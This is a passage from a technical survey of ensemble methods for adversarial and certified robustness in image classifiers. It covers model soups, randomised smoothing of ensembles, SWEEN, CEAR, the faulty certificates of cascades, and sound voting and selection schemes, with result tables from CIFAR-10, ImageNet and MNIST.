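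One soup of four networks reached 82.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.6% for a standard model and 76.9% for the robust network. Averaging the four networks' outputs gave 81.3%. But Croce and colleagues chose the soup's weights for accuracy on altered and unusual photographs and report no attacks on it, so its clean accuracy does not show a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attacks.

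Croce and colleagues also varied the radii at which the robust members were trained. Soups with members trained at the full radii averaged 59.5% accuracy over eight ImageNet test sets, compared with 59.1% at half the radii and 59.0% at a quarter. Smaller radii raised accuracy on some sets close to ordinary photographs and lowered it on sets where robust features mattered more. Croce and colleagues suggest combining several radii in one soup, but each soup they tested had robust members from only one of the three settings.

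### Recent work on several radii or norms

*Towards One-for-All Robustness* takes a different approach to covering several radii, by training one network on all of them. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws a radius at random for each training example and chooses radius zero with probability $M/(M+N)$, where $N$ is the number of nonzero radii and $M$ sets the weight on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the results in per cent were:

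| Network | $M$ | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 92.1 | 80.4 | 66.7 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 92.8 | 80.6 | 66.8 | 44.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 94.2 | 82.6 | 69.4 | 48.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 94.6 | 82.3 | 68.9 | 46.6 |

If the attacks are comparable, the second ResNet-18 has about 13 points more clean accuracy and about 4 points less robust accuracy than the *SORA* network trained only at 8/255, without the extra computation of an ensemble. The comparison is fair only if that ResNet-18 uses the same settings at every radius, because a defender doesn't know how large a change to expect.

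To resist attacks in several norms, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) starts with two networks trained against attacks in different norms and finds a curve through parameter space that connects them. Networks at different points on the curve resist different attacks, and the method uses some of them as ensemble members. A router then sends each input to one member, so no single set of parameters has to compromise between norms. An attacker may be able to fool the router as well as the member, as happened with the mixing network in adaptive smoothing, so attacks need to target both together.

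### Calibration of the members

None of these studies fits a temperature to each member before combining them. Saligrama and Leclerc average the members' probabilities, as do Yang and colleagues, and MRBoost averages raw scores. The issue did come up in attack design, where Pinot and colleagues chose to average losses because, as Dbouk and Shanbhag recount, two models' raw scores can have completely different ranges. Choosing a member at random needs no calibration because it doesn't involve comparing members' confidence.

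Separate temperatures would probably change little for eight networks with the same design, training recipe and radius, but they could matter more for members trained at different radii. Robust models tend to be less confident than standard ones, so a small-radius member may well be more confident than a large-radius one. Under a large attack, the small-radius member is also more likely to be wrong, and its confident wrong answer could outweigh a correct answer from the large-radius member. Temperatures fitted on clean images might not correct this.

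## Ensembles of certified models with different noise levels and radii

Showing that an ensemble is robust requires a proof, since attacks can only show that it is fragile. The proof has to cover the ensemble as a whole, because certificates for its members do not automatically carry over to their combination. Randomised smoothing makes such a proof easy to get, since it works with any classifier, including an average of several networks.

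### Averaging before smoothing

Smoothing an ensemble means running every member on each noisy copy of the image, averaging their scores, and counting the label with the highest average as one vote. The usual formula then turns the vote share into a certified radius. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) proves that the formula also holds for weighted averages, even when the weights depend on the input.

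Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why averaging enlarges the radius. Noise makes a network's scores fluctuate, and some fluctuations are large enough to change its vote. Different networks react somewhat differently to the same noise, so averaging cancels part of the fluctuation. Take the lead, which is the top label's score minus another label's. If $k$ similar networks have leads with correlation $\zeta$, then

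$$\frac{\text{variance of the ensemble's lead}}{\text{variance of one network's lead}}=\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}.$$

An ensemble of ten uncorrelated networks has a tenth of the variance of a single network, while ten perfectly correlated networks give no reduction. For a correlation $\zeta$ between these extremes, the ratio of ensemble variance to single-network variance falls towards $\zeta$ as the ensemble grows.

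Suppose there are two labels, and one network's lead for the right label is normally distributed over noisy copies of an input, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The network classifies $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ of the copies correctly, which at $\sigma=0.5$ certifies a radius of 0.50. Averaging ten such networks with $\zeta=0.5$ keeps the mean lead at 1 but reduces its variance to 0.55 (a standard deviation of 0.74). The ensemble therefore classifies $\Phi(1/0.74)=91.1\%$ of the copies correctly and certifies a radius of 0.67. Three networks would certify 0.61, and the radius could not exceed 0.71 with any number of networks. If the mean lead is negative, averaging makes the ensemble wrong on more of the copies.

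Horváth and colleagues estimated these quantities for one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image, using up to 50 small networks. By their estimate, an ensemble of 50 raises the expected certified radius by 191%, while taking 50 times as many votes from one network raises it by only 28%. Extra votes tighten the estimate of the vote share but do not increase the share. The benefit is largest for images near a decision boundary, so the 191% does not indicate a typical gain.

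The gains over a whole test set are smaller. The table shows certified accuracy (%) on 500 CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma=0.5$ for single ResNet-110 networks and ensembles of ten. Consistency training penalises a network for changing its prediction between noisy copies of the same image.

| Training | Networks | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 1 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
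| Ordinary noise | 10 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| Consistency | 1 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 22.4 |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 26.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 30.4 |

With ordinary noise training, the ensemble is more accurate on clean images, and its certified accuracy is nearly 8 points higher at radii 0.5 and 1.0. The gains are much smaller for the other two methods, probably because their networks already predict more consistently. On ImageNet at $\sigma=1$, an ensemble of three networks with ordinary noise training raised certified accuracy at radius 2 from 19.4% to 23.2% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

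An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation of one network, but using that computation for more votes from a single network helps much less. On CIFAR-10, the single network did better only at radii that the ensemble could not certify with its smaller number of votes. Small networks can also replace a large one. Three ResNet-20s had a higher average certified radius than one ResNet-110, with less than half the parameters.

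Horváth and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for certification. When only one radius needs to be certified, their procedure starts with 100 votes and takes more only if the result is unclear, dividing the permitted chance of error among the stages. On each noisy copy, it first runs five of the ten members and skips the rest if those five agree. Together, these two changes made certification 67 times faster at a radius of 0.25. The certificate remains valid when members are skipped because the skipping rule is part of the classifier being smoothed.

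### SWEEN and the choice of noise level

SWEEN, an earlier method from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020), freezes the trained networks and learns a weight for each one on noisy images. Liu and colleagues point out that smoothing and weighted averaging commute when smoothing means averaging a network's probabilities over noisy copies of the input, so averaging the smoothed networks gives the same result as smoothing their average.

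That identity alone would not explain the gains, because with two labels the average of the members' probabilities cannot exceed the highest of them. But in the experiments, Liu and colleagues certified their models with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which counts only the ensemble's top label on each noisy copy. If three members each vote correctly on 80% of the copies, with independent errors, their average vote share is 80%, but a majority of them is right on 89.6% of the copies. At $\sigma=0.5$, this raises the certified radius from 0.42 to 0.63.

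The SWEEN results suggest that ensembles also change which noise level is best. The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10 for one ResNet-110 and for an ensemble of six networks of different depths.

| Model | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.25 | 79.6 | 50.8 | 34.4 | 0 |
| One network | 0.5 | 68.7 | 46.7 | 35.4 | 25.0 |
| Six networks | 0.25 | 84.2 | 59.5 | 42.4 | 0 |
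| Six networks | 0.5 | 71.7 | 53.9 | 41.6 | 31.0 |

At radius 0.75, a single network does slightly better with $\sigma=0.5$ than with $\sigma=0.25$, while the ensemble of six does slightly better with $\sigma=0.25$. Lower noise requires a higher vote share to certify a given radius, and averaging helps the ensemble reach it. Using six networks at $\sigma=0.25$ instead of one at $\sigma=0.5$ adds 7 points of certified accuracy at this radius and 15.5 points of clean accuracy. At radius 1.0, $\sigma=0.25$ certifies nothing because the number of votes is limited.

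Neither method fits a temperature to each member. Horváth and colleagues average raw scores with equal weights, which they found to work well for networks with the same design and training. SWEEN's learned weights can reduce the influence of a poor member, but they cannot correct its confidence without also changing its influence on every decision.

### When an ensemble is more robust than its members

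Zhuolin Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, identify two properties that make an ensemble robust: large confidence margins and diverse gradients. A calculation for one rival label shows why. Let member $k$ have weight $w_k$, a lead of $m_k$ over the rival, and a gradient $g_k$ that gives the direction in which its lead rises fastest. Let $\beta$ limit how quickly the gradient of any label's score can change. The rival cannot overtake within radius $r$ if

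$$\Big\|\sum_k w_k g_k\Big\|_2\;\le\;\frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{r}-\beta r .$$

Replacing $-\beta r$ with $+\beta r$ gives a condition that every ensemble robust at radius $r$ must meet. Larger leads raise the right-hand side, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel on the left.

For example, if we ignore $\beta$ and two equally weighted members each have a lead of 1 and a gradient of length 1, the radius is 1 when the gradients point the same way. When they are perpendicular, their average has a length of 0.71, so the radius is 1.41. An attacker then needs a larger change because the direction that reduces one member's lead fastest does not affect the other's.

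In *Certifying Ensembles*, Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023) reach a less favourable conclusion. Their certificates generalise those based on a Lipschitz constant by using the full set of possible gradients, which accounts for the gradients' direction as well as their length. Each member's worst gradient may occur at a different input, so the certificates cannot depend on gradients cancelling at the image in question.

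Three outcomes are possible. The ensemble may certify every change that any member certifies, and more besides. It may fail to certify changes that all its members certify. Or its certificate may lie in between. For members that are equally sensitive to changes in the input, the outcome depends on the gap between the ensemble's two highest probabilities:

- **A larger gap than any member's.** One member gives labels A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other gives 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Each has a gap of 0.2. The average is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which doubles the gap.
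- **A gap of zero.** One member gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. Each is confident, but the average is a tie, so the ensemble certifies nothing.
- **A gap in between.** If both members choose A and have the same second choice, the ensemble's gap is the weighted average of theirs.

Petrov and colleagues also bound the best case. If the largest gap of any member is $r$ and there are $K$ labels, the ensemble's gap is at most

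$$r+\frac{1-r}{2}-\frac{1-r}{2(K-1)} .$$

With ten labels, the increase is at most 0.22 for a member with a gap of 0.5 and at most 0.04 for one with a gap of 0.9. Ensembling therefore helps little when the members are already robust. The smaller gains from ensembling models trained with consistency training or SmoothAdv fit this pattern.

If the members of an ensemble agree on the top label, the ensemble's certificate is at least as large as the smallest of theirs. But the ensemble can correct a member's mistake only when the members disagree, which is also when their certificates can cancel. In experiments by Petrov and colleagues, the ensembles had smaller certificates than their individual members on more than half of the inputs.

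This result and those for smoothed ensembles concern different kinds of certificate, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Petrov and colleagues certify a weighted average from its members' gaps and sensitivities. Horváth and colleagues have the ensemble label every noisy copy of the input and then count the labels, so the certificate improves whenever averaging the members corrects a label. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that certificates that do not rely on Lipschitz constants may be larger than their theory predicts.

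### Putting certified members on a common scale

A weighted average of networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a constant of at most 1, as *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (2021) proves for the l-infinity norm. The average can be certified in the same way as a single network. If the constants differ, the scale of the scores matters. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) notes that scaling up a network's scores increases its margin without making it more robust, so it divides each member's margin by a measure of that member's sensitivity before choosing weights.

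Suppose model A scores cat 6 points above dog and has a Lipschitz constant of 4, while model B scores dog 2 points above cat and has a constant of 1. By the l2 formula $R=\text{gap}/(\sqrt2L)$, A's certified radius is 1.06 and B's is 1.41. Averaging the raw scores gives cat, the less robust model's prediction. Dividing each model's scores by its Lipschitz constant before averaging makes the gaps 1.5 and 2, so the ensemble predicts dog.

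Dividing by the Lipschitz constant works like temperature scaling, except that the divisor equalises sensitivity instead of matching confidence to accuracy. The two divisors can differ, so a calibrated ensemble may not have the largest certificates.

### Training members at different noise levels

The ensembles above use the same noise level for every member. Sadig and colleagues vary it in CEAR, their ensemble of five networks. Each member's training noise differs from a base level $\sigma$ by a random amount of up to half $\sigma$, so at $\sigma=0.25$ it lies between 0.125 and 0.375. For certification, all members receive copies of the input with the same noise, so the usual formula still applies.

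Sadig and colleagues train the members on teacher networks' probabilities, softened with temperatures from 2 to 6. These temperatures change the training labels and do not calibrate the finished members. In weighted voting, each member's weight is proportional to its certified accuracy on held-out images. Members with certified accuracies of 50% and 40% would have weights in the ratio 5 to 4, so weighted voting is close to a plain average unless the members' accuracies differ greatly.

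The table compares the same and varied training noise under weighted voting, in per cent.

| Dataset, σ | Radius | Same noise | Varied noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0 | 79 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.75 | 31 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0 | 68 | 68 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 1.0 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 0 | 47 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 1.0 | 15 | 20 |
| TinyImageNet, 0.125 | 0 | 45 | 48 |
| TinyImageNet, 0.125 | 0.4 | 16 | 20 |
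| TinyImageNet, 0.25 | 0 | 37 | 42 |
| TinyImageNet, 0.25 | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |

On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, varying the noise level across ensemble members lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 0.75 by 5 points. At $\sigma=1$, it raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 5 points with no loss of clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rises at both noise levels. A plausible explanation for the gains in certified accuracy is that members trained on heavier noise still classify the most distorted copies of an input correctly, but this would not explain the higher clean accuracy on TinyImageNet.

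The effect depends on how the members vote. Sadig and colleagues also tried the geometric median, which is the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' lists. Outliers affect it less than they affect an average. With this rule, varied noise on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$ lowered clean accuracy from 79% to 72% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 51% to 45%. Varied noise helped only at larger radii or higher noise levels.

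The comparison has only two baselines, a single smoothed network and a SWEEN ensemble that Sadig and colleagues trained themselves. Their SWEEN ensemble is much weaker than the original. At $\sigma=0.25$ it has 77% clean accuracy and 30% certified accuracy at radius 0.75, while Liu and colleagues reported 84.2% and 42.4% for six networks. CEAR with varied noise reaches 76% and 36%, which is also below the original SWEEN results. The training setups differ, so this does not show that varied noise is harmful, but it weakens the claim that CEAR outperforms earlier ensembles.

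The published figures are whole percentages without error bars, so differences of a point or two mean little. Some are also suspect. On TinyImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at radius 0.5, which is impossible because every certificate at 0.5 also covers 0.4. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, CEAR is listed at 5% for radius 2.0, but certifying any image at that radius would take more than the usual 100,000 votes.

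CEAR also adds noise at prediction time to hide the gradients attackers follow. In a test on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.03, attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 60% against SWEEN. These attacks targeted one member at a time, so they are weak evidence of how either method would perform against an attacker who targets the whole ensemble. The certificate covers every attack within its l2 radius, whether or not the gradients are hidden.

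### Certified models fail on the same images

An ensemble gains most when its members fail on different images, but certified models often fail on the same ones. Mao and colleagues compared the six certified models in their benchmark on MNIST at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Each model failed to certify about 6% of the 10,000 test images, and all six failed on the same 452. If their failures were independent, all six would fail together on about $0.06^6$ of the images, which is practically none.

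A system that picks one of the six models for each image could therefore certify at most 95.48% of images, even if it always picked the best model. TAPS, the best single model, certifies 93.95%. Averaging the models could in principle certify an image that none of them certifies alone, as happens when averaging corrects votes under smoothing. But this requires models that react differently to the same changes, and the shared failures suggest that these six do not differ much.

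Most of the shared failures are real errors by TAPS, not just failures to prove robustness, so combining verifiers would not fix them. TAPS leaves 605 images uncertified and misclassifies 534 of those either before or after an attack. Only the remaining 71 could be failures of proof alone, so at least 381 of the 452 shared failures must be real errors.

The six models share an architecture and training data, and all use interval bounds during training. More varied members might fail on fewer of the same inputs, though varying only the depth may not help much. In the SWEEN experiments at $\sigma=0.25$, six networks of different depths certified 59.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, and eight ResNet-110s that differed only in their random seeds certified 60.4%. The comparison is rough because the second ensemble had more and larger networks.

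### Cascades and their faulty certificates

Instead of averaging outputs, a cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the prediction of the first one that can certify the image. If none can, it returns the last member's prediction without a certificate. This looks like a simple way to combine models with different radii or certification methods, and certified accuracy appears to rise because each image needs only one successful member.

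A cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is correct, because a different member may answer at a nearby input. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove this with a counterexample in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*.

1. At image $x$, the first member answers "eight" but cannot certify it. The second certifies "three", so the cascade returns "three" with a certificate.
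2. At image $x'$, less than $\epsilon$ away, the first member certifies "eight". The cascade now returns "eight".

The second member's certificate holds, since that member still predicts "three" at $x'$. The first member's certificate at $x'$ is also correct, because that member predicts "eight" at both images. Only the cascade's prediction changes, because the cascade has switched members.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that looks for such switches and tested it on cascades that Eric Wong and colleagues published in 2018. The table shows their results for the larger convolutional networks, in per cent.

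| Dataset, norm, radius | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.1 | 95.55 | 96.27 | 13.27 |
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.3 | 58.02 | 65.50 | 9.65 |
| MNIST, l2, 1.58 | 43.96 | 74.50 | 35.81 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 16.04 | 20.83 | 17.15 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 36/255 | 50.26 | 58.72 | 57.17 |

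Accuracy under attack was below the claimed certified accuracy in every case, which would be impossible if the certificates were valid. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the claimed certified accuracy was 96%, but accuracy under attack was 13%. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues say that a cascade under attack is almost always less accurate than the certified accuracy of its best member, but this held in only 7 of their 15 cases, all on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 cascades may still be less robust than measured here, because a stronger attack could find more switches.

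Taking the largest of several certificates is safe if they all concern the same model. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) does this for smoothed classifiers, applying several radius formulas to the same set of votes. The choice of formula affects the certified radius but not the classifier's predictions.

### Sound ways to vote and to select

Mangal and colleagues also give a voting rule with valid certificates. Each member votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. The result is certified if the winner's certified votes outnumber the strongest rival's certified votes plus all the uncertified votes, because every member without a certificate could switch to that rival. For example, if three of five members cast certified votes for cat, one casts a certified vote for dog and one vote is uncertified, the result is certified because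 three is more than two.

How much this helps depends on which images each member succeeds on. Mangal and colleagues imagine three members that are each accurate and certified on 50 of 100 images, with exactly two succeeding on each of 75 images. The ensemble's certified accuracy is then 75%. If the successes were independent, it would stay at 50%. If all three members succeeded on the same 25 images and each succeeded alone on 25 others, it would fall to 25%. Voting therefore needs members whose successes overlap in pairs, which Mangal and colleagues found hard to achieve on real datasets. The shared failures in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues are another obstacle, since no vote among those six models can certify an image that all six fail to certify.

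ACES, a 2022 design by Miklós Horváth and colleagues, avoids the error in cascades by also certifying the choice of model. For each image, a smoothed selector chooses between a smoothed model and a more accurate standard model. When it chooses the smoothed model, the certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the selection and the label, as in Dual Randomized Smoothing.

Images that the selector sends to the standard model get no certificate, but they benefit from that model's higher clean accuracy. A fixed-weight mixture like Bai and colleagues' has no selector to certify, but its robust member must outweigh the standard one throughout the ball, which shrinks the radius. In ACES, the standard model has no influence where the selector provably chooses the smoothed one, so the label keeps its full radius there. ACES is instead limited by its selector, which must classify very noisy images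 to certify its choice over a large ball. The selector's mistakes either lose a certificate or send an image to the less accurate model.
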